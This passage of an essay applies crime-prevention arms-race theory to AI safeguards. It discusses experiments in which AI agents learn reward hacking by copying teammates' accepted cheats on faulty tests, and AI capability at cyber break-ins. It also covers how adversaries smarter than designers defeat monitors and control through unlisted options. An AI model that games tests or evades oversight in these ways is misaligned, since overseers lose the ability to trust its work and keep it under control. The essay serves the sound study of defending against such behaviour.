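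News of the group's projects spread quickly. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of its first message, and over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on it during the main phase of the attack soon joined in. When OpenAI rebuilt the service behind an earlier board and erased its contents, agents had a new board running four days later. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to displacement. But joining a project is easier than mastering a technique, and one set of techniques that agents packaged for others appeared in only about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and only in small trials.

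Experiments can show whether agents behave alike because a method has spread among them or for other reasons. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems with a faulty test much like Ozer and Nti's. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of members' work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

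Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the latest work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. Where honest agents posted warnings, only 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds.

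These agents may have learned a method from the record, or they may have learned that cheating was allowed. The difference matters to a designer, because clearer rules could deal with the second problem but not the first. Vaid found evidence of both:

- **Permission:** lone agents who read that work passing the visible tests would be accepted cheated in 30 of 68 cases, with no example to copy. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent.
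- **Method:** an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them cheated. Showing lone agents a working cheat from no named source raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

An agent that understood the faulty test could work out the trick on its own, so the experiments don't show how quickly a difficult technique would spread. Not every model used the trick. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

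The habit did not last well either. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation, at 70 per cent compared with 32 per cent for those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 per cent against 32. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. A burglar remembers what worked last year, but an AI agent may start afresh unless notes, shared records or further training preserve the lesson. Training could preserve it for much longer. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite the research organisation Transluce, which judged that a pattern of agent activity going back to March 2026 is "consistent with, but does not prove" learning across training runs.

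The assumption that methods spread slowly fails when agents can see each other's work, at least for easy methods. It is harder to judge the assumption that offenders seldom invent new methods. Epoch's models mostly reused existing ideas, but the agents in the July evaluation found a general cheat in hours. Neither result measures how often agents devise something their designers could not have anticipated.

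Cutting off communication between agents would slow the spread of methods, but many agents might still adopt the same one. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that copies of one model may respond alike to the same situation without learning from each other. Ekblom's warning about identical locks is more serious if the burglars are identical too, because each may find the way in without being told.

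## Arms races between offenders and designers, and what speed changes

When an adversary finds a way past a safeguard, the designer can respond with a better one, and the adversary can then look for a way past that too. Ekblom described this as an arms race in two papers from the late 1990s. If he is right, the quality of any one safeguard matters less than how quickly each side can respond to the other.

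### Move and countermove

Ekblom is certain that every preventive measure will eventually become obsolete, so designers can only delay this. He complained that people in crime prevention had treated their work as a one-off job, much as doctors once saw antibiotics as a miracle cure. He compared crime prevention to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to keep running to stay in the same place.

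His main example is the safe, whose history he takes from the criminologist Neal Shover. The race began in the mid-19th century. By about 1900, safe-crackers had forced manufacturers to use manganese steel, which resists drilling and fire. After the First World War, oxyacetylene torches that could cut through the steel became widespread, and manufacturers responded with walls of alternate layers of steel and copper, because copper carries heat away. From the 1920s to the 1950s, safe-crackers therefore worked on the locks, sometimes buying one legally and taking it apart to study it. After the Second World War, drill bits tipped with carbide or diamond made the walls vulnerable again, until manufacturers developed laminates that broke most of the bits. Better alarms also took away the time that thieves needed. By the end of the 20th century, safe-cracking had almost died out.

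Most rounds of this race lasted a decade or more, so a manufacturer could design a better safe, sell it, and expect it to protect customers for years. The torch and the hard drill bit came from industry, so a manufacturer who watched only thieves would have missed them. The manufacturers eventually won, which is encouraging for designers, but they won because defeating the alarms took expensive electronics and expertise that most thieves could not get, and a better-equipped opponent might have carried on.

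Ekblom calls the period before offenders get round a new measure its "breathing space", which is much the same as its protective life. He expected this period to shrink because technology was changing ever faster, though he did not measure it. Some designers had already planned for short protective lives. In the Second World War, the Allies introduced a radio navigation aid for bombers on the assumption that the Germans would need six months to understand and counter it. Mondex, an experimental electronic payment scheme in Britain, planned to bring out a new card chip every two years to stay ahead of fraudsters.

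A race can also restart for reasons unrelated to crime. Small shops with a counter and plenty of staff prevented almost all theft. Supermarkets displaced these shops by selling more, but also gave thieves far more opportunity. Supermarket owners tolerated the losses for a while before turning to store detectives and electronic tags.

Ekblom's test for the people responsible for keeping crime low is whether designers develop new methods of prevention faster than offenders adapt. Manufacturers of safes passed this test over the course of a century, though not in every decade.

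### Obsolete safeguards left in use

Old safeguards can stay in use long after better ones are invented. An army whose government sees the need can scrap a whole class of weapons and re-equip, but most locks and alarms belong to private individuals, who replace them when it suits them and have less reason to hurry if they are insured. Ekblom calls the result "field obsolescence". He put the half-life of British cars at ten years, meaning that half of the cars on the road at any time would still be there a decade later.

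His main remedy is to design products so that their security can be upgraded. A manufacturer can fit a standard lock that can be swapped for a stronger one, and have the stronger one ready before anyone needs it. Customers then pay for extra security only where crime makes it necessary. The product also has to stay fairly simple, because a security system can become so complex and interconnected that its designers can make only small changes to it.

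Ekblom also recommends that regulators specify what a safeguard must achieve rather than how to build it. For example, a standard might require a lock to withstand 20 kilograms of force and 20 minutes of picking by an expert. Manufacturers could meet it in different ways, so learning to defeat one lock would not teach a burglar to defeat them all. Somebody would still have to repeat the test over time, because a lock that withstood experts for 20 minutes in 1997 may withstand later ones for only five.

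Variety limits the damage from a new method, but it doesn't make a first success less likely. Suppose each lock design has a 10 per cent chance of being defective. If every house has the same lock, burglars have a 10 per cent chance of being able to enter all of them. If the houses are divided equally among ten unrelated designs, burglars can still enter a tenth of the houses on average, but the chance that they can enter at least some rises to 65 per cent. A police force would prefer the ten designs because they rule out most of the very bad outcomes, while a designer for whom a single break-in would be a disaster would prefer the single design. Variety helps that designer when the adversary has to get through several different safeguards in turn, as with different locks on the same door.

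### Steering locks in Germany and Britain

Offenders can also learn to defeat a safeguard while it is still reaching its users. For this reason, Clarke conjectured that Germany did better by requiring steering locks on all cars than Britain did by fitting them only to new ones. Ekblom compares the German policy to a full course of antibiotics, which kills bacteria before they can evolve resistance.

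The evidence that introducing a security device gradually helps thieves learn to defeat it is weak. Ekblom cites the continued low level of car crime in Germany, which could have had many causes. The immobiliser is a partial counterexample, because Dutch motorists acquired it gradually, yet thieves needed about ten years to disable it. Gradual introduction may help thieves learn, but how hard the device is to defeat also matters.

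An AI developer has one advantage over either government. If its agents run on its own computers, it can change the safeguards around every copy on the same day. But the owners of outside systems that an agent might attack will update them one at a time, as British motorists did.

Some doctors take the opposite approach and try to slow the evolution of resistance with small doses, which help the body's own defences while putting little pressure on the bacteria to change. Ekblom suggests that a mild preventive measure could likewise slow crime without forcing offenders to adapt. That would suit a shop that can tolerate some theft, but not a designer who has to prevent every offence. Such a designer can still avoid teaching the adversary unnecessarily, for example by following Lemieux and Abouzeid's advice to keep a monitor's findings out of the training reward.

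### An illustrative model of protective life

A simple model can separate the effects of speed from those of skill. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that a designer builds a safeguard to withstand an adversary *M* times as capable as today's, that the adversary's capability doubles every *t* months, and that rollout takes *D* months. Capability reaches *M* times its present level after *t* × log₂(*M*) months, where log₂(*M*) is the number of doublings needed. The protective life that remains after rollout is therefore:

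*t* × log₂(*M*) − *D*

Suppose a safeguard works until capability has grown 16-fold, or four doublings (*M* = 16), and takes 18 months to roll out (*D* = 18). If capability doubles every 24 months, the safeguard lasts 4 × 24 − 18 = 78 months after rollout. If capability doubles every 4 months, the result is 4 × 4 − 18 = −2 months, so the same safeguard is obsolete two months before it is fully in use. With the same 4-month doubling time, if AI tools cut the rollout to 6 months, the safeguard lasts 10 months after rollout.

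Each doubling of *M* adds only *t* months, so a larger margin compensates less when *t* is short. A safeguard twice as strong lasts two years longer when *t* is 24, but only four months longer when *t* is 4. With an 18-month rollout and a 4-month doubling time, a designer who wanted the original 78 months would need a margin of nearly 17 million.

Faster adversaries also make field obsolescence worse. Suppose cars leave the road steadily, with Ekblom's ten-year half-life. If a lock fails 78 months after it was fitted, 64 per cent of the cars that carry it are still in use, compared with 94 per cent if it fails after 10 months.

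The model leaves out a good deal:

- Capability may improve in jumps, so a designer may get no warning from the trend.
- The designer may misjudge *M*. Overestimating it fourfold costs two doubling times, which is four years if *t* is 24 but only eight months if *t* is 4.
- An adversary may go round the safeguard rather than through it, in which case the margin is irrelevant.
- An adversary that could defeat a safeguard may not try, or may find the attempt too expensive.
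- A partly completed rollout protects some people, and designers can repair a safeguard without replacing it.
- Some safeguards, such as good encryption, depend very little on how clever the adversary is.

### Measured doubling times

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly AI models are improving at cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target system. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, known as the model's time horizon. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, improved faster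 than either trend.

Other measurements are similar. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, applies the same approach to software engineering, and AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

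The table puts these figures into the illustrative model, with *M* still at 16.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Protective life with 18-month rollout | Protective life with 6-month rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 21 months | 33 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 14 months | 26 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 5 months | 17 months |
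| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1 month | 13 months |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | −1 month | 11 months |

A time horizon is only an indirect measure of the ability to defeat a safeguard. AI models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and succeed at others that people find hard. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. But the result does not depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months for the period before Mythos Preview. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task to keep results comparable over time, which understates what the newest models can do.

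Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and AISI put its time horizon at 16 minutes. A safeguard with a sixteenfold margin over that model would take an expert just over four hours to defeat. With time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, models would have needed almost 19 months to catch up. But by the following spring, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks every time. Designers also can't rely on release dates to decide when to review a safeguard, because a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had managed before, without a new model release.

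AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but both Astra models broke in on every run they completed. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

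The median cost of a successful break-in also fell, from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. This matters because a safeguard's protective life ends when adversaries can defeat it routinely, not when one of them first does so at great expense.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company would be. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports AISI's caveats that nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and that the network lacked the most recent security updates. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards against misuse, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result is therefore evidence about fixed defences working unattended, as most locks and many computer systems have to.

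### Patching against exploitation

For software, the race usually starts when somebody discloses a flaw. The supplier issues a patch, a small update that removes the flaw, and each organisation has to install it before an attacker exploits the flaw.

Attackers usually moved faster than defenders before the models of 2026 appeared. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that among flaws that were exploited, the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. Together, these figures suggest that organisations typically left such a flaw open for about seven weeks after the attacks began.

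Governments now expect the gap to matter more. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years". After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to install patches within hours and expose less of their systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An organisation that takes 55 days to install patches would have to work at least fifty times faster to do so within hours.

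### Whether faster designers can keep up

Designers have AI tools too, and can use them to find and repair flaws. AISI used frontier models to look for set-up mistakes in its own cloud computing systems. It found some, and says that correcting them made the systems materially more resilient. The methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results, so AISI still needed skilled staff.

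In the illustrative model, faster rollout helps a great deal, but only up to a limit. Cutting *D* from 18 months to 6 adds a year of protective life. With a 4-month doubling time, however, even an instant rollout (*D* = 0) gives only 16 months. The designer must then produce another safeguard with a sixteenfold margin over a much more capable adversary, and keep doing so. With a 6-month rollout, this means a new safeguard every 10 months, or twelve in a decade. The original designer, facing a 24-month doubling time, needed a new one only every six and a half years.

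Early access to new models would give defenders a head start, but its value depends on how soon attackers obtain something as good. AISI compared the best closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The best open-weight model of June 2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. In the worked example with a 4-month doubling time and an 18-month rollout, a delay of 4 to 7 months changes the protective life from −2 months to between 2 and 5 months against attackers who have only open-weight models. That helps a bank, but not a developer whose possible adversary is its own newest model, because that adversary has the capability first.

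Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) offers an argument more favourable to defenders. In its simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low but the defender when it is high enough.

A simplified calculation shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equal success. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed.

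| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker finds, on average |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 95% | 1 |

At first, more searching mostly turns up flaws that the other side has not found. Later, the defender has already found nearly everything that the attacker finds. AI could therefore make software less secure for a while and more secure in the end. *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes governments and companies rushing in October 2026 to fix severe flaws that AI had revealed. We would expect such a rush somewhere in the middle of the table, but also if software security were simply getting worse.

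The later improvement depends on three conditions that may not hold. The stock of flaws has to be limited, but programmers and their AI tools keep writing software with new flaws. The defender has to install each repair before an attack, which brings back the problem of rollout. The two sides also have to be about equally good at finding flaws. If the attacker finds 95 per cent of the flaws and the defender finds only half, the attacker alone knows about nearly half of them, and further investment by the attacker slightly raises that share.

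As AI tools uncover new flaws, organisations race to patch them, and the rush can itself cause glitches. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports a run of failures that November at organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration. The failures appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said it had no sign that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, and it is unclear how many resulted from hurried patching.

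Testing a patch before installing it reduces the risk of an outage but gives attackers more time to break in. Suppose that one more day of testing would reduce the chance of a serious outage from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and that an outage would do as much harm as a break-in. The extra day is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that day is below 2 per cent. As attackers get faster, a sensible organisation will test less and accept more outages, so it may be worse off than when attackers were slow, even if it keeps them out.

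### Leaving the race

Ekblom thought it better to avoid an arms race than to take part in one. He gives the example of two reptiles that lived about 250 million years ago. The predator, *Dimetrodon*, evolved a sail on its back that probably let it warm up early in the day and catch prey that were still sluggish. *Edaphosaurus*, one of the animals it hunted, evolved a sail too, so both had to carry one and neither had gained much.

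Sometimes a designer can remove what the two sides are fighting over. Ekblom's example is British vehicle tax, which drivers proved they had paid by displaying a paper disc. A government could make the discs harder to forge, or it could collect the money through fuel tax and leave no vehicle tax to evade. The National Cyber Security Centre's advice to expose less to the internet works in the same way, because an attacker cannot get better at breaking into a service that is no longer there. An AI developer can similarly decide not to connect an agent to a system, but then loses whatever useful work the agent would have done with it.

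Rivals may also agree to slow down. In the 1920s the United States, Britain, France and Japan agreed by treaty not to build battleships, and for some years they kept to it. They raced to build cruisers instead, because the treaty didn't limit how many each country could have. An agreement that slowed the growth of AI capability would extend the protective life of many safeguards. In the worked example with an 18-month rollout, lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 8 adds 16 months of protection, while cutting the rollout to 6 months adds 12. Like the naval treaty, such an agreement would work only as far as it covered the capabilities that mattered.

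Although Ekblom specialises in designing against crime, he ends by suggesting that where technology gives offenders the advantage, it may be better to put effort into conventional law enforcement and changing offenders until the balance shifts back. For AI, changing the offender would mean alignment. Ekblom didn't expect programmes for changing offenders to be enough by themselves, because he assumed that plenty of offenders would remain and keep improving their methods.

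## What it means for an adversary to be smarter than the designer

Safe-crackers sometimes got ahead of safe-makers, but the makers understood a cutting torch as soon as they saw what it had done to a safe. An AI system might get ahead of designers in a different way, by being more intelligent than they are. That could mean any of four things:

- It thinks faster, and works out in an hour what takes the designer a month.
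- It works in greater numbers, for instance as thousands of copies of one model.
- It chooses better among the options that both sides know.
- It knows of an option that the designer did not consider, an unlisted option.

The agents in OpenAI's July evaluation were fast and numerous, but a designer can plan for speed and numbers. It is harder to plan for options the designer hasn't listed, as a simple game shows.

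### One guard and two storerooms

Suppose a guard can protect only one of two storerooms at a time. Storeroom A holds goods worth 10, and storeroom B holds goods worth 5. A thief picks one without knowing where the guard is. The thief takes everything in that storeroom if it is unguarded, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a guard can cover only one of two rooms each night, and a thief would take 10 from room A or 5 from room B if that room were unguarded. If the guard covers A with probability *p*, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − *p*) from a raid on A and 5 × *p* from a raid on B. These are equal when *p* is 2/3, and each is then 3.33. Covering A more often would increase the expected loss from a raid on B, and covering it less often would increase the expected loss from a raid on A. The guard should therefore roll a die each night, covering A on a one to four and B on a five or six. This limits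 the expected loss to 3.33 however intelligent the thief is, because both rooms are equally good targets and thinking harder gains the thief nothing.

If the only thief in the district always goes to B, a guard who knows this can stay at B and lose nothing, whereas a guard who rolls the die would lose 3.33 per raid on average. Situational prevention reduces losses in a similar way, by studying what a particular kind of offender does and placing protection accordingly. But a thief without the habit of going to B will go to A and take 10. If the chance that the next thief lacks the habit is *q*, a guard who stays at B loses 10*q* on average, which is better than rolling the die only if *q* is below one in three.

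Finally, suppose the thief knows about a loading hatch that the guard has never noticed, and the hatch leads to other goods worth 8. The thief takes 8 every time, so the limit of 3.33 no longer holds. A guard who knew about the hatch and could cover it would spend 53 per cent of nights at A, 41 per cent at the hatch and 6 per cent at B, which would limit the expected loss to 4.71. Most of the increase from 3.33 to 8 therefore comes from the guard not knowing about the hatch, rather than from the hatch existing.

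### Speed, numbers and better choices

A safeguard is sound if no option on the designer's list can cause more than some acceptable loss, *L*. An adversary that chooses better will find the most damaging option on the list more reliably, but even that option causes a loss of no more than *L*. However intelligent the adversary is, it can do more damage only by using an option that isn't on the list.

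The guard's limit of 3.33 applies to a single raid, so thieves who act faster or in greater numbers can take more. Thirty raids would take 100 on average. If two thieves raided both rooms on the same night, one room would always be unguarded, and they would take 6.67 on average from a guard who rolled the die. A single thief who could see where the guard was before choosing a room would take the same average amount.

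These cases don't contradict the argument, because raiding repeatedly, raiding together and watching the guard first are all options that a careful designer would list. A four-digit padlock is secure against someone who has time for a few guesses, but not against someone who can try all 10,000 codes. A designer's list is therefore incomplete if it includes "guess the code" but not how many guesses an adversary could make.

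Speed and numbers also help an adversary find options the designers did not list. If each searcher has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular gap, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 independent searchers will notice it. Copies of the same AI model tend to look in the same places, so 300 copies would probably do worse. Designers can use many searchers too, for instance in a red team.

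### Cognitive uncontainability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" if people cannot hold in their minds everything it might do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves, so people who play worse than the computer cannot predict all its moves.

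A sound safeguard can work even when nobody can predict what the adversary will choose. Nobody could predict which move Deep Blue would make, but anyone who knew the rules of chess could list every legal move in a given position, usually a few dozen. If all of them were harmless, it wouldn't matter which one the computer chose. An adversary that is better at choosing among known options, as Deep Blue was, is less worrying for a designer than one with options nobody has listed.

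In a small enough domain, people can contain even a perfect player. Arbital points out that a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. This assumes the player can only place noughts and crosses. A player who could also pay a bystander to punch the opponent would have an option outside the rules. Every game takes place in the real world, which has far more options, so a designer who wants a short list of options has to make sure the adversary is confined to it.

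Yudkowsky also describes a strong form of uncontainability, in which the agent knows facts that people don't and can use them in ways that people would not recognise as likely to work. Somebody in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might think of running river water over its surfaces. They would not know enough physics to tell from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would cool anything. They would have to watch it run or hear an explanation.

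The strong form is worse for designers because a red team could find and describe an attack of this kind, and the designer might still see no danger in it. How likely this is depends on how well people understand the domain. Chemists know why no chemical reaction can turn lead into gold, so nobody needs to worry that a brilliant chemist will find one that does. People understand human psychology and large computer systems much less well, and they still regularly discover surprising weaknesses in both.

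### Strategies that people could not devise or detect

Carlsmith considers superhuman strategies the central difficulty in restricting what an advanced AI can do. People might be unable to devise such a strategy, unable to recognise it in progress, or both. The designer's remedy depends on which of these is the case.

| | People can recognise it in progress | People cannot recognise it in progress |
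|---|---|---|
| People could have devised it | Designers can block it beforehand or catch it | Designers have to think of it and block it beforehand |
| People could not have devised it | Designers have to catch it | Designers need help from something abler than people |

Recognising a harmful strategy is often easier than inventing it, so oversight can catch some strategies that a list leaves out. A shop assistant who has never thought of a trick may still notice somebody performing it. Oversight must also use few enough resources to be applied widely and work quickly enough to stop the harm. Carlsmith treats these as further problems, though easier to solve given enough computing power.

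An adversary doesn't have to be cleverer than the designer to have an option the designer didn't list. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other hired to protect it. The defender could have thought of any one of the thefts, but there are too many to block, and most would look innocent until it was too late. Two equally clever people may also think of different things. If Bob tries hard to escape from a prison and fails, Fred may still get out by thinking of something that didn't occur to Bob.

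A museum that hires more robbers will steadily lengthen its list of robbery strategies, but this helps much less if nobody available to the museum could devise or recognise the strategy a smarter robber would use.

### What AI has found that experts missed

Mathematics provides unusually clear evidence that AI can find things human experts have missed, because experts have published their failed attempts at many famous problems and computers can check whether a new proof is correct.

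The closest parallel to an unlisted option comes from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which states that any method must take at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

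In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and then Anthropic disproved the hypothesis. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, OpenAI's paper gives a method whose exponent grows in proportion to *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). For large enough *n*, that is smaller than *cn* for any fixed *c*. Theorists had spent 27 years building on the assumption that no such method could exist.

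The discovery showed that such a method exists, but the method is no threat to anything in practice. Ignoring a constant, the factor multiplying *n* in the exponent is still 0.97 for a million variables and falls only to 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables.

People also understood the discovery soon after seeing it. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof, and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported that a simpler refutation was available. Because experts could follow the method, even though they had not devised it, it was not an example of strong uncontainability.

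In November, both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an *n* × *n* grid of numbers. If the conjecture is true, no method can calculate the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as the exponential of (log *n*)^(4/3), up to a constant in the exponent. That is faster than any fixed power of *n* but slower than an exponential in *n*.

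The method of proof matters more here than the result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes both proofs as a difficult compression step followed by diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that neither proof used Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme aimed at a closely related question that the proofs also settled. At least one important ingredient had been available for decades while some experts pursued other approaches.

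An option missing from the designer's list may consist of known parts that nobody on the designer's side has put together. Henry Yuen describes a similar case in his own field. In 2016 he partly solved a problem about how fast the chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls when the players share quantum entanglement. OpenAI has since proved the full result. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his 2016 paper stopped and gets past its limitations with techniques that specialists in other branches of mathematics probably knew collectively. About a month before the proof, he had tried an older model, GPT 5.5, on the problem, and it had made little progress. A designer could look for some such options by consulting specialists from several fields, but would have to guess which fields.

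Some of the new proofs were much harder to follow. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to find. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, called part of its construction "alien craziness" and could not read the paper without help from AI. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), people appeared to understand almost none of the proofs the day after the release.

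The papers were not necessarily beyond human understanding. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reported that most or all of them were hard to read, even for experts, but that a colleague asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one. A designer might likewise need an AI to explain an attack, and would then have to trust that AI.

Experts had also misjudged what was possible and how soon it would happen. In January 2026 Gasarch expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in 10 to 20 years. Another of the 372 results solved a problem about quantum computers that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. Someone who relies on expert opinion to list options may therefore leave one out because the experts think it is impossible.

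AI may be better at finding unlisted options in mathematics than elsewhere, because mathematical problems have exact criteria for a solution and an AI system can check its attempts without anybody trying to stop it. The companies also published successes, so readers can't calculate how often their systems failed. A designer therefore can't use these results to estimate how likely an AI agent is to find a way past a particular safeguard. But after these results, decades of failure by human experts are weaker evidence that no way past exists.

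### Uneven ability

The systems that solve these problems also make elementary mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote groups of four closely related questions and ran each one several times to measure consistency as well as ability.

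The five best models gave the right answer on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts. They scored 100 per cent when one success in repeated attempts was enough, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores would probably be higher on easy questions chosen at random.

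An adversary's inconsistency protects a designer more when failed attempts have consequences. An adversary that can try repeatedly without penalty needs only one success, so its best performance matters most. If a single failure would expose it, its consistency matters more. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 97 per cent chance of success, works only 54 per cent of the time if the adversary can't repeat a step. A designer can therefore exploit an adversary's unreliability by ensuring that failed attempts are noticed and have consequences. A designer who uses an AI model as a monitor faces the same problem as the adversary, because the monitor has to be right every time.

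Even within visual perception, how models rank depends on the ability being tested. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first in 11 of them and tied for first in three, but other models beat it in the other seven. The best score for counting was only 27.5 per cent.

Comparisons with people are just as mixed. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra did better than people in every category of question about real scenes, but people did better than all the models in their ordinary form on questions about simulated scenes. On real scenes, Astra led by 7 percentage points on questions such as which object is closer, and by 14 points on questions about whether something lay within a given distance. These gaps are approximate because the people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

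### Whether "smarter" has a single scale

If ability is this uneven, calling an adversary smarter than the designer may seem meaningless. One may be better at mathematics and the other at counting mugs, and there is no obvious way to weigh these skills against each other.

This is a reasonable objection to ranking minds from dull to brilliant, but the argument about unlisted options requires only that the adversary know one harmful option the designer doesn't. A designer may know a thousand ways into a building and an adversary only ten, but a safeguard that works against all thousand may still fail if one of the ten isn't among them.

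An adversary can be less able than the designer overall and still find strategies that surprise the designer. Arbital describes an AI system that performs worse than people in general but searches possibilities that people find hard to handle. Its strategies could still surprise them, and many stories about computer programs finding absurd solutions fit this description. Carlsmith expects the abilities of early advanced systems to be uneven, so a system that is not superintelligent might still have strategies that people can't detect.

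Ability is uneven, so it makes more sense to measure the capability gap at the task of defeating a particular safeguard than to compare general intelligence. But to measure it, the designer needs to know what that task involves. A designer who measures an agent's skill at picking locks learns little about its skill at finding windows or entrances that aren't on the plans.

### Whether restricting options still helps

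Writers on AI risk have often been pessimistic about confining a superintelligence, an AI system vastly better than people at every intellectual task. Carlsmith quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's prediction that "sooner or later, it will out". A superintelligence would presumably know of many options that nobody had listed. Carlsmith shares much of this pessimism but still thinks option control is worthwhile.

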